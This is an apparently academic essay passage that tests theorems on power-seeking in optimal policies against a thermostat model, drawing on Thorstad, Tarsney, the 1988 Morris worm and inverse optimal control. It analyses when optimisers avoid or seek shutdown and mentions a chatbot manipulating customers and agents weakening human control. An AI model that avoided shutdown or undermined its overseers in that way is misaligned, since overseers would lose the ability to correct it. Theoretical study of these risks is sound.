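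We can show that an optimiser is retargetable from the form of its procedure, without solving any planning problems. Turner and Tadepalli present this as the point of their results, which cover most parameter settings even when computing the decision for any one of them is impractical. By contrast, we can work out a thermostat's decision just by reading its dial.

A constant rule can also appear to have opposite tendencies depending on what we count. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish picking a random outcome and going there from picking random actions, and compare this to driving to a random destination versus turning the steering wheel at random. A faulty controller that picks one of the four actions at random at every step keeps the power on with its first action with probability 3/4. But it can never come back from Off, so the chance that it is still running after ten steps is (3/4)^10,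 or about 6 percent. It therefore favours staying on if we count first actions, but favours Off if we count the room's state after ten steps. Both results hold for every reward function because they depend only on the rule and the layout of the room.

### Turning the dial

Turning the dial on a thermostat is retargeting in one sense. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) calls a system retargetable if a tiny physical change gives it a different target while leaving it just as good at reaching targets. A robot that carries a vase to a certain spot is retargetable, because changing a few memory cells can send the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not. A heated room with a thermostat is retargetable, since a small turn of the dial changes the temperature it settles at from 20 °C to 22 °C.

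Changing a thermostat's setpoint can also count as retargeting in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, because their parameter does not have to be a reward function. In one of their examples it is a number from 1 to 6, where 1 leads to death and the other five lead to survival. Suppose a thermostat's dial has three positions, 18, 20 and 22 °C. One position holds the room at 20 °C and two hold it at other temperatures, so the thermostat with its dial is 2-fold retargetable from 20 °C to the other temperatures. Here the definition is not satisfied vacuously, but the conclusion adds little to the fact that two of the three positions make the room leave 20 °C.

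No position on this dial cuts the power. Shuffling the positions can change the room's temperature but never leads to Off, so the definition is again satisfied vacuously for the comparison between staying on and shutting down.

To bring reward functions back in, suppose that a person knows the rewards and sets the dial to the best of the three temperatures. The 24 orderings then come out as follows:

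| Where the room ends up | Optimiser | Thermostat fixed at 20 °C | Person setting the dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 20 °C | 6 | 24 | 8 |
| 22 °C | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Off | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The person and the thermostat together do respond to rewards. They still stay on in all 24 cases, including the 6 in which Off has the highest reward. They stay on because no setting shuts the system down, not because of any preference for keeping options open.

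Some dials have an "off" position. If we add one to the three temperatures and treat it as leading to Off, the system becomes 3-fold retargetable from Off to the temperatures, this time non-vacuously. Three of the four positions keep the heating on. If the manufacturer marks ten more temperatures on the dial, 13 of the 14 positions do. The theorem holds for both dials, but the ratio reflects only how many positions the manufacturer marked. It doesn't measure how often people will turn the heating off, and it gives no reason to expect the thermostat to resist when they do.

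### The cases that Turner and Tadepalli set aside

Turner and Tadepalli list three situations in which their results do not apply or are not a cause for concern. One is a procedure that is not retargetable, such as the stubborn rule. Another is an AI system whose goals match human interests. They give the example of a robot mapmaker, because we would want it to keep itself from being deactivated.

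The last case is a procedure that is retargetable over actions rather than final outcomes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, suppose the player will die unless the first action is "down". A procedure that can be retargeted among the five actions tends to pick one of the other four, so the player dies. Yet survival is optimal for most reward functions over outcomes, so "down" is the optimal first action for them. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful in practice.

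A plain heater with a manual switch belongs here. Its switch selects the next action, "heat" or "don't heat", and where the room ends up depends on the weather. A thermostat's dial is more useful because it selects an outcome. The dial doesn't quite fit any of the three situations, because it is retargetable over final outcomes but the set of outcomes is harmless. A fixed law isn't a perfect fit either, because it falls under the first situation only when it favours the smaller set, as the stubborn rule does.

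### One device and a family of possible devices

The word "tend" in these theorems refers to a family of objectives. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that capable agents have an incentive to weaken human control, but still notes that the tendencies are "not facts about any fixed agent".

Thorstad's objection extends this point to optimisers. In the eight-state environment, an agent that assigns a value of 3 to End, 2 to L1 and L2, 1 to R1 and R2, and 0 to everything else will shut itself down. If the values of End and R2 were swapped, going right would be best, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad considers the reply that the agent could easily have had the swapped values, and finds this unconvincing for agents that have learned their values reasonably well. For example, a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at -100 could not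 easily have had those values reversed.

How strongly this objection applies to an optimiser depends on how its reward function came about. If the reward function hasn't been chosen yet, the shuffled versions at least describe what the same procedure would do with other inputs. They can't describe this for a thermostat, because it doesn't take a reward function as input.

The people who design a fixed law could use a reward function to choose it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes agents from other systems in a similar way, but considers changes in the effects of actions as well as in the goal. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

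One example from Kenton and colleagues is a mouse on an icy floor with a square to its left and a square to its right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left. They contrast this with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water very well, but it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider.

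Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat alone as an agent, just as they do not count a rock as one. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room. At 19.4 °C the rule "heat if below 20 °C" switches the device on, and the room gets colder. The next reading is further below the setpoint, so the device stays on, and the room keeps cooling until the device can cool it no further. The thermostat follows the same rule as before, even though the rule now moves the temperature away from the setpoint. Designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat to do the opposite, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

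The theorems could therefore apply to the process that produces a control law. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the process that produces a policy, and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. When people write a law by hand, that process is their design work. If a manufacturer received each of the 24 reward functions in turn and built the best of the 64 policies for it, 18 of the 24 products would stay on. That count describes the manufacturer's whole range of products, whereas predicting what a particular installed thermostat will do requires reading its rule.

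### A fixed program that spread: the Morris worm

A fixed law can still be dangerous, because someone can write a fixed program that gathers resources. If the theorems add no information about a fixed law, they also don't show that it is safe.

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm in 1988. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) defines a worm as a program that runs independently, uses up its host's resources to maintain itself, and can copy itself in full to other machines. *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, a US appeals court, upheld Morris's conviction for computer crime, sets out the facts.

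Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm, so the program first asked whether the computer already had a copy, and normally copied itself there only if the answer was no. But Morris expected other programmers to protect their machines by making them give a false yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh yes.

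The worm's rule is a fixed feedback law in the same sense as a thermostat with hysteresis. The answer it receives is the measurement, copying is the action, and a count of earlier answers is the memory. The rule contains no reward function, so we could assign new rewards to every possible state of the 1988 internet and the worm would copy itself exactly as before. If A is staying on one computer and B is spreading, the worm is vacuously retargetable from A to B, but this again only restates that Morris programmed it to spread.

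Yet the worm's behaviour fits much of what Omohundro and Bostrom expected of agents with goals. It took computing time from machines across the United States, and it had a built-in defence against people who wanted to keep it out. Morris did the means-ends reasoning behind these features. He worked out that false answers would get in the way of his purpose and wrote the countermeasure into the program. He saw no need for self-preservation, so the worm had none. It stopped running whenever its host computer was shut down, typically every week or two, and Morris was relying on this to stop copies from piling up.

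When Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988, he had badly underestimated how often it would check the same computer. A machine that answered yes 70 times would receive ten extra copies, and each new copy also spread. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities slowed down or crashed. According to the Second Circuit, the cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Reynolds reports that it was gone from most computers within 48 to 72 hours, mainly thanks to computer science staff at research universities.

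Morris realised that the worm was spreading too fast, and he and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The worm kept copying itself every seventh time a machine responded that it already had a copy, because its rule did not depend on whether it was spreading as Morris had intended.

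## Reachable states and fixed actuators

The theorems don't apply to a thermostat, and the fact that its behaviour doesn't depend on a reward function is enough to explain why. Saying that it never chooses among future states makes the same point in terms of the room's states. Its limited actuator, which controls only a heater, doesn't conflict with any assumption of the theorems, though it matters a great deal for what an optimiser could do in the thermostat's place.

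### One future from each state

From 20 °C, an optimiser picks one of 16 visit distributions according to the rewards. The thermostat has only one from each starting state.

We can measure the difference by replacing the maximum in POWER with the law's own visit distribution f. The score of a state s is then

(1 - γ)/γ × average of [f · r - R(s)]

Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The discounted visits after the first add up to γ/(1 - γ), and each is to a state whose reward averages 1/2, so together they are worth 1/2 × γ/(1 - γ) on average. Multiplying by the factor in front, (1 - γ)/γ, leaves 1/2.

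The score does not depend on how the control law divides its visits among the three temperatures. A thermostat that holds 20 °C, a controller that cycles through all three, and a controller that has lost power all score 1/2.

An optimiser scores higher because it chooses after seeing the rewards. A person who sets the dial to the best of the three temperatures also benefits from this, but can't choose Off:

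| Starting state | Fixed thermostat | Person setting the dial | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 20 or 22 °C | 1/2 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Off | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If we remove the power-cutting action from the model, the optimiser's score at the three temperatures also drops to 3/4.

With other distributions of rewards, the thermostat's score at any temperature is the average reward of 20 °C, and the score of Off is the average reward of Off. A distribution that favours warm rooms will therefore rank a running thermostat above an unplugged one, but only because 20 °C has a higher average reward than Off. Adding more temperatures that the room could reach would not change the thermostat's score.

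A POWER of 0.8 at 20 °C describes what an optimiser, rather than the regulator on the wall, could do from that temperature. Turner and colleagues address a related problem in an appendix. They point out that although some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a version of POWER that uses whatever policy a limited agent would come up with for each reward function.

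The example is an environment with 10^(10^10) actions and only five final states. From the start, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to the fifth. If rewards are drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and γ = 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2 on average. After some exploring, it will probably have found only the three final states that many actions lead to, and its average rises to 3/4, the expected value of the best of three rewards. An agent that knows how to reach all five averages 5/6.

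Which position is more powerful depends on how much the agent knows. The half-informed agent has more power on the left (2/3, against 1/2 on the right), while the fully informed agent has more on the right (3/4, against 2/3 on the left). A thermostat has the same score as the agent that knows nothing, but unlike that agent, it will never learn.

We could also build the lack of choice into the environment by modeling the room with a single action, "do what the thermostat does". This is still a finite MDP, and the theorems still hold. But the single action is optimal for every reward function because there is no other, so we can conclude only that the device will take it.

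### Heating and not heating

Even if an optimiser ran the heater, most of its decisions would hardly affect its POWER. Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues covers two states that can each reach the other in one step with certainty. If all rewards lie between b and c, the POWER of the two states differs by at most

(c - b)(1 - γ)

The reason is that an optimiser in the worse state can move to the better one and carry on from there. Call the worse state s and the better one s′. Moving to s′ and then acting optimally gives

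POWER(s) ≥ (1 - γ) × average R(s′) + γ × POWER(s′)

Since POWER(s′) is at most c and the average of R(s′) is at least b, rearranging the inequality gives the bound. This means that being in the wrong state loses one step, which has a weight of only 1 - γ.

In the heated room the three temperatures have equal POWER, because the controller can jump between any two of them. Suppose instead that the heater is slower and can move the room only between neighbouring temperatures. An optimiser then has to spend a step at 20 °C to get from 18 °C to 22 °C. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the POWER of 18 °C falls to about 0.791, while that of 20 °C is still 0.8. This difference of 0.009 is well within the bound of 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the difference is about 0.001.

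By the formal definition, a thermostat set to 20 °C seeks POWER when it heats this room from 18 to 20 °C, because POWER rises by 0.009. A thermostat set to 18 °C lets the room cool from 20 to 18 °C, which lowers POWER by the same amount, so the sign of the change depends on the setpoint.

Real controllers make decisions much more often than this, so each one matters even less. Suppose a reward one hour away counts for 90 percent as much as an immediate one, and the controller acts once a minute. Then γ is about 0.9982 per step, and the bound for neighbouring states is about 0.0018. If heating for a minute moves the room up one notch and not heating moves it down one, the two resulting states are two notches apart, and applying the bound twice gives 0.0035.

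Proposition 5.5 does not cover the loss of power from 20 °C to Off, because Off never leads back. The gap of 0.3 between the two states stays the same however close γ is to 1. It depends on Off being permanent, not on the heater being off. If a timer always returned the room to 20 °C after one step in Off, the bound would apply, and the gap could be no larger than 0.1 at γ = 0.9.

The decisions that matter are therefore the irreversible ones. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot moving through a room with a vase. Proposition 6.9 suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it strictly reduces the available options. Similarly, if the temperature in a house drops far enough below zero, the pipes burst, and heating can't mend them. A thermostat set to 20 °C keeps the pipes from freezing, but it would heat a house without pipes in the same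 way.

### What a limited actuator limits

The theorems depend on which states an agent's actions can reach, not on how many actions it has. A thermostat can only switch a heater on or off and will never gain a third action, but this doesn't explain why the theorems don't apply to it, because every MDP in the theorems also has a fixed, finite set of actions. Pac-Man can only move up, down, left or right, yet he can reach thousands of long-run outcomes. The lottery-like environment above has more actions than anyone could write down but only five final states.

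Suppose again that the room loses h units of heat for each degree it is warmer than the outdoors, and that it is 0 °C outside. A heater with a maximum output of 22h can't keep the room above 22 °C. With a heater that can supply 44h, the room can settle at any temperature up to 44 °C. In a model with states two degrees apart, the controller can now reach 14 temperatures instead of 3.

An optimiser's POWER rises from 4/5 to 15/16 if it can reach any of the states in one step, and Off is then the best state in 1/15 of the reward assignments instead of 1/4. The thermostat set to 20 °C holds the room at 20 °C with either heater, and its score stays at 1/2. The actuator can affect whether the thermostat reaches its set temperature, but it doesn't change the control law. If the heater wears out and can supply only 19h, the thermostat runs it at full power indefinitely, and the room settles at 19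 °C.

Limited actuators can, however, stop an optimiser from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the controller has no action that cuts its own power, but at every step there is a small chance that someone unplugs it, and this chance is the same at every temperature. All policies then make the same expected number of visits to Off. The reward of Off therefore adds the same amount to the value of every policy and does not affect which policy is best. Even a perfect optimiser would neither avoid shutdown nor seek it. This result follows from the limits of the actuator and does not depend on the control law being fixed.

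It also depends on what surrounds the heater. Suppose now that the people in the room never unplug the controller at 18 or 20 °C, but always do so once the room reaches 22 °C. The heater is the same as before, but it can now bring about a shutdown. An optimiser that cares about its long-run average reward can stay at 18 °C, stay at 20 °C, or end up in Off, since it can no longer stay at 22 °C. In 16 of the 24 reward assignments it keeps the room cool enough to stay on. In the other 8 it overheats the room in order to get itself unplugged. (A thermostat set to 20 °C stays on in all 24, and one set to 22 °C gets unplugged in all 24.)

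### Absolute power over a small room

The heated room gives neat results partly because its controller can do anything the model allows. Turner and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.4 that the POWER of a state can't exceed the average of the highest reward anywhere in the environment. A state attains this maximum if the agent can move from it to any state in one step, with certainty, and stay there. All three temperatures meet this condition, so each has a POWER of 4/5, the most that any state could have in a four-state model with the same rewards.

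Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows why this makes behaviour easier to predict. The paper measures power by the set of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. One situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some others. An agent that maximises expected utility, and whose utilities are random with no outcome favoured in advance, is strictly more likely to choose the more powerful situation. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the more powerful situation with probability 1.

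Tarsney applies this to survival. A destroyed agent has just one lottery, the one that results from doing nothing. With some idealisation, a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power. The argument fails for a thermostat because a running thermostat also has just one lottery, since it can't choose to do nothing. The room is at 20 °C when the thermostat is running and cold when someone has unplugged it. Neither set of lotteries contains the other, so plain inclusion doesn't rank the two situations.

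For an optimiser, too, many situations have no ranking. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such agents are likely to choose, unless we know more about their goals. The proof uses two options, which look like this when there are four outcomes:

- The agent rules out one outcome, and each of the other three has a probability of 1/3.
- The agent raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and each of the other three has a probability of 1/6.

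An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers to rule that outcome out, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to make that outcome more likely, which gives it an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without knowing which kind of agent we have, we can't say which option it is more likely to choose.

If one option offers absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, the uncertainty disappears because no option can be better for any goal the agent might have. Tarsney adds that almost absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries. The predictions are therefore strongest for agents with a good chance of getting such power. They are much weaker in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and rules out other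 good things, such as a quiet private life.

By this standard, a controller in the heated room has absolute power, but only over four outcomes. If we also distinguish outcomes by fuel bills, the weather or what the neighbours are doing, a device that controls one heater has very little power. The count of 18 to 6 depends on the model being so small, so we shouldn't apply it to an optimiser in a real house. Tarsney notes that absolute power may be impossible for anyone if we distinguish outcomes finely enough.

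### Who decides what the states are

This raises the question of whether the theorems describe the world or only our way of dividing it into states. A commenter called ofer raised this problem with Turner, using the example of a student who writes about every action in a blog that no one reads. If we include the blog in the state, no two histories lead to the same state. The environment becomes a tree in which every state has the same number of branches, so all states have equal POWER and the tendency to seek power disappears.

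Turner once agreed that the results depend on subjective choices, but argues against this in *MDPs are not subjective*. Engineers who build an agent choose its inputs, such as camera images or Pac-Man screens, and its possible outputs, such as numbers from 1 to 10 sent to its actuators. These choices form an interface between the agent and the world. If what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and what it does, the interface and the world together determine the MDP.

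Turner rejects the suggestion that the game-over screen in Pac-Man could be 5 googolplex different states, saying that this is a false claim about the agent's inputs. If it were true, we could write reward functions that give those states different rewards, and optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

In the comments on the essay *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, a commenter whom Turner addresses as Adam objected that the subjective step is the choice of interface. For example, we could model Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by ghost, and living happily ever after. Staying alive would then offer no more options than dying. Turner answered that there need not be one correct interface. To predict what a particular agent will do, we work out what follows from the interface it actually has, the environment, and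 the reward functions we think it might receive.

ofer also proposed a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far. If the chatbot keeps writing after the customer has closed the window, every message leaves it with equally many futures, and POWER is again the same everywhere. Turner agreed and saw no problem, because most goals in that setting don't favour any particular kind of message. ofer replied that a capable enough chatbot could manipulate the customer and take control of resources. To Turner, this switched from a model of a conversation to a model of the world. They did not settle the matter, but ofer accepted one point that covers the heated room: where an agent can lose its ability to influence its environment, POWER generally goes with keeping it.

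Turner's argument works well for an existing optimiser, since anyone can inspect its inputs. If the optimiser has not been built yet, Adam's point holds, because its designers still have to choose. An on-off thermostat, however, distinguishes only two situations, "below 20 °C" and "not below 20 °C". How soon one changes to the other depends on how cold the room is, so what the device registers next depends on more than what it registers now and what it does. Turner's condition therefore fails, with the odd result that the device itself doesn't determine which MDP it is in, and any model with more states is our own choice.

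The choice doesn't affect the result for a fixed law. The calculation that gave 1/2 used only the total number of visits and the average reward per state, so it gives 1/2 with or without a blog, regardless of the number of states.

### Cutting a temperature into states

For an optimiser, the theorems' result depends heavily on the number of states. The theorems require finitely many, but temperature is continuous, so the modeller must divide it into steps. Between 18 and 22 °C there are 5 states in whole degrees, 41 in tenths and 401 in hundredths. Suppose the optimiser maximises its long-run average reward and can hold the room at any of these temperatures. Off remains a single state, so it is best in 1/6, 1/42 or 1/402 of the reward assignments. Using finer steps therefore makes the optimiser seem much more likely to stay on, although the room and the heater are the same.

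Dividing Off into several states shifts the count the other way. If the controller's display froze at the last temperature it had measured, like Pac-Man's game-over screens, there would be 41 Off states, one for each of the 41 temperatures in tenths of a degree. An Off state would then be best in half of the assignments, and the tendency to avoid shutdown would disappear.

Thorstad turns this into an objection by replacing End in the eight-state environment with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent can go from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. These states correspond to harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do by going left or right. Proposition 6.9 then implies that, for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as good as going to either side.

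Three states are enough for this if the agent can also stay in each of them. One corresponds to the gate and the other two to R1 and R2. This removes the obstacle to comparing End with going right under Proposition 6.9. The majority grows with more states. Suppose Dreamland has 96 states, the agent maximises its average reward, and a single state has a reward of 1. Of the 103 versions of this reward function, 96 favour Dreamland, 4 favour one of the two sides, and 3 are ties.

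Thorstad sees two possible replies. A defender of the theorems can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, because we can give agents a Dreamland and they will choose to enter it. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but a defender who makes it must give up the way of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

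Turner's remarks on Pac-Man suggest how a defender could accept Dreamland without accepting that it makes agents safe. If an agent's reward function can assign unrelated rewards to a million ways of counting sheep, then most versions of that function favour Dreamland, just as most would favour dying if the ghost led to 5 googolplex states. But people don't build agents by picking a version at random. An agent rewarded only for keeping a house warm gets nothing for counting sheep, and adding more ways to count them won't draw it to Dreamland. This reply saves the theorem, but it depends on the agent's particular reward function, which brings it close to Thorstad's complaint that shuffled values don't affect what an agent does.

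The same applies to the thermometer. Most ways of assigning unrelated rewards to 401 temperatures treat 20.00 °C and 20.01 °C as differently as a comfortable room and a freezing one, which nobody wants from a heater. If we allow only goals that give neighbouring temperatures similar rewards, a finer scale no longer adds much. But the swap argument then fails, as it does when every goal must include a setpoint.

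## The objection that every stabilising law is optimal for some cost

The thermostat's policy is optimal for some reward functions, such as the one that rewards only 20 °C. One could object that if a regulator's law is optimal for some cost function, it is an optimal policy, so theorems about optimal policies should cover it. On this objection, it doesn't matter that an engineer wrote the law by hand without a cost function in mind, because an optimiser with the right cost function would behave identically.

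Control theorists call a control law inverse optimal if it is optimal for some cost function. They have shown that a very wide range of laws have this property. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so minimising the cost is the same as maximising the reward.

### Working backwards from a law to a cost

Optimal control normally starts with a cost and looks for the best law. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, reversed the problem. They took an optimal policy and the equations of the system as given, asked which criteria lead to that policy, and found methods of solution in some simple cases. A year later, Kalman gave a complete analysis for linear systems with one control variable, in *When Is a Linear System Optimal?*

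Kalman's costs are quadratic, like those of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). An LQR is the feedback law that minimises a quadratic cost on error and effort for a linear plant. The heated room gives a simple example. Let x be the room's temperature minus the setpoint, and let u be the heating beyond the steady amount that holds the room at the setpoint. Then

dx/dt = ax + u

where a describes what the error does if the controller makes no correction. In a room that loses heat, a is negative. With time in hours and a = -0.1, an error shrinks at a rate of 10 percent an hour. The proportional law u = -kx changes the equation to dx/dt = (a - k)x, so the error dies out whenever k is greater than a. (There is no offset here because u leaves out the steady heating.)

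The LQR cost is the total over all future time of

qx² + ru²

where q is the price of error and r is the price of effort. To find the best law, suppose that the lowest possible total cost from an error of x is px², for some number p. At each moment, the best u minimises the running cost plus the rate at which the remaining cost changes:

qx² + ru² + 2px(ax + u)

This is smallest when u = -(p/r)x, so the best law is proportional, with k = p/r. Its value at that point must be zero, because any cost paid now comes off the cost that remains. Substituting u = -kx and p = rk gives

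q/r = k(k - 2a)

Working backwards from a = -0.1 and k = 0.5 gives q/r = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A controller with a gain of 0.5 therefore behaves exactly like an optimiser that weights squared error 0.35 times as heavily as squared effort. When a is negative, q/r is positive for every positive gain, so proportional control of such a room is always optimal for some cost of this form.

### Kalman's test

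The answer is different for a plant whose errors grow on their own, such as a chemical reactor in which the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. Then a is positive, and the law stabilises the plant when k > a, but q/r is at least zero only when k ≥ 2a. Gains between a and 2a bring the error to zero, but they would be optimal only for a negative q, which means the cost falls as the error grows.

Kalman's general result uses a quantity called the return difference. To find it, an engineer could cut the loop just before the actuator, feed in a steady oscillation, and measure the gap between that signal and the one that comes back round the loop. The return difference is this gap relative to the signal that went in. Kalman proved that a stable law is optimal for a quadratic cost if and only if the absolute value of the return difference is at least one at all frequencies. Engineers already used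 this quantity to measure how well feedback reduces the effects of variations in a system's components.

For the one-variable plant, at frequency ω, the square of the return difference's absolute value is

(ω² + (k - a)²) / (ω² + a²)

This is at least one exactly when (k - a)² ≥ a², which for positive gains means k ≥ 2a. The test therefore agrees with the formula for q/r. Three cases show the difference between stabilising a plant and passing the test:

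| a | k | Does the error die out? | q/r | Return difference at frequency zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.1 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.35 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.03 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | Yes | -0.0075 | 0.5 |

*A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (Karafyllis, Vokos and Krstic, 2024) recounts that Kalman asked whether every stabilising law for a linear system is optimal for a meaningful cost, and that the answer was no. Taken literally, the objection is therefore false for costs that consist only of a penalty on error plus a penalty on effort.

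### A cost for every stabilising linear law

The objection becomes true if we allow quadratic costs to include a term that depends on the product of error and effort. Theorem 4 of *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) covers linear plants in discrete time, where the controller acts at separate steps. It shows that every linear feedback law that stabilises such a plant is the LQR solution for some quadratic cost per step. This cost is positive-definite, meaning that it is zero when error and effort are both zero and positive otherwise.

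They report that the same results hold in continuous time, so we can check the law that failed Kalman's test, with a = 0.1 and k = 0.15. It is optimal for

0.0125x² + 0.2xu + u²

This cost has a natural meaning, though it may look contrived. Since dx/dt = 0.1x + u, the cost equals (dx/dt)² + 0.0025x², so the law is optimal for someone who dislikes both error and rapid change. The same construction works for every stabilising gain, with (k - a)² in place of 0.0025.

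One of the two proofs of Theorem 4 starts from a much less informative cost, (u + kx)², the squared difference between what the controller does and what the law prescribes. The law's own cost is always zero, so no controller can have a lower one. The proof then adds terms that change the total cost of every stabilising law by the same amount. These terms keep the laws in the same order and can make the cost positive-definite.

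Zanon and Bemporad also prove that infinitely many quadratic costs lead to the same law. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, had earlier worked out the conditions under which two different criteria produce the same optimal feedback law. A regulator's behaviour is therefore not enough to identify a unique cost that it is minimising.

### Nonlinear laws

Working backwards is even more attractive for nonlinear systems, where finding the best law for a chosen cost is rarely possible. According to Kim, Todorovski and Krstić (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization*, storing the solution on a uniform grid for a robot arm with more than three joints would take at least a terabyte.

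Kim and colleagues study how to park a vehicle that moves like a unicycle. They start with a function that measures how far the vehicle is from being parked and derive control laws that always reduce it. Each law minimises a cost on position, angles and effort. One of these costs barely penalises small efforts, but its penalty grows without bound as effort approaches a fixed limit. The resulting law approximates a relay, which switches between full effort in one direction and full effort in the other.

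They also describe Kalman's recipe for making a law optimal, which is to at least double the gain of a stabilising law of a suitable form. In the one-variable plant, any stabilising gain is greater than a, so doubling it gives more than 2a, which passes the test. The unicycle's gain doesn't need doubling because the unicycle stays where it is when nobody drives it. This corresponds to a = 0, for which q/r = k² is positive at every gain.

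*Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers* (Krstić and Bhan, 2026) also discusses factors of two, in connection with Sontag's formula, a general recipe for stabilising nonlinear systems. The full formula gives an inverse-optimal law. Using half as much effort still stabilises the system, but the resulting law is not inverse-optimal in the same sense. In the paper's own method, the designer chooses how to penalise effort, then calculates a law and a penalty on the state for which that law is optimal.

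Other work extends these results to other kinds of system. Karafyllis and colleagues find a quadratic cost for laws that control a moving tank of liquid. Lu, Lyu and Yu (2025), in *Inverse optimal design of input-to-state stabilizing homogeneous controllers for nonlinear homogeneous systems*, give sufficient conditions for systems whose equations scale in a regular way. *Global Exponential and Inverse Optimal Stabilization of a 3D Nonholonomic Vehicle* (2026) proves a general result for systems that, like the unicycle, do not move without a control input. That result compares the law only with other controls that bring the state to zero, so it shows that the law is the best way to settle the system but does not show whether settling it is better than switching the controller off.

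### Why one cost is not enough

Many regulators, including proportional control of a heated room, are optimal for a reasonable cost, which supports the first half of the objection. The second half depends on the inference that if a law is optimal for some cost, the theorems predict what it does.

A policy that cuts the power immediately is a counterexample to this step. In the four-state room, it is optimal when Off has the highest reward, just as the thermostat's policy is optimal when 20 °C does. If optimality for one reward function were enough, the theorems would have to make the same prediction for both policies, even though the thermostat's policy stays on indefinitely and the other shuts down at the first step.

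Requiring the policy to be the only optimal one doesn't help. Of the 64 policies, four are uniquely optimal for some reward function. Each goes straight to one of the four states and stays there. Three of them keep the power on and one does not, the same ratio as 18 to 6, but finding out whether a particular controller is one of those three requires looking at its rule.

Without any restriction on costs, the objection proves far too much. Any rule at all is optimal for a cost that charges for departures from the rule. Zanon and Bemporad give an example that makes the plant unstable. The error at the next step is 0.9x + 0.1u, and the law is u = 2x, so the error grows by 10 percent at every step. The law still has a total cost of zero under (u - 2x)². By the same reasoning, the Morris worm was optimal for a cost of 1 each time it failed to do what its program specified. (Turner and colleagues'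 reward functions depend only on states, so a cost on actions fits their model only if the state also records the latest action.)

The theorems concern what happens when the reward function changes and the policy changes with it. Suppose the owner of the room with a = -0.1 starts to care more about temperature, so q/r rises from 0.35 to 1.2. The optimal gain is now 1, since 1 × (1 + 0.2) = 1.2. An engineer who recomputed the LQR law would install that gain, but a fixed controller keeps its gain of 0.5, and its total cost is about 21 percent higher than the minimum. The controller's optimality for the old cost had no effect on how it responded to the new one.

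### Single reward functions

A defender of the objection could point out that the theorems don't require uncertainty about the goal. Turner and colleagues state that their key results apply to individual reward functions as well as to probability distributions over them. If we find one reward function for which the thermostat is optimal, it seems we can apply the theorems to that function.

We can apply the theorems to a reward function for which the control law is optimal, but they then describe that reward function's whole orbit. Take the reward function that gives 1 to Off and 0 to each temperature. Its orbit contains four reward functions, each giving 1 to a different state, and three of them make it optimal to stay on. The theorem is true of this orbit, but the reward function we started with makes it optimal to shut down. Starting with the reward function that gives 1 to 20 °C produces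 the same orbit, although its optimal policy is to stay on.

A count over a reward function's orbit gives a prediction about that one function only if the orbit has no other members, which requires all states to have the same reward. Every policy is then optimal, including those that shut down, so the prediction is that all policies tie.

### Quadratic costs do not survive shuffling

Another problem with moving from control theory to the theorems is that the costs that make regulators optimal belong to a narrow class, and shuffling them produces costs outside that class.

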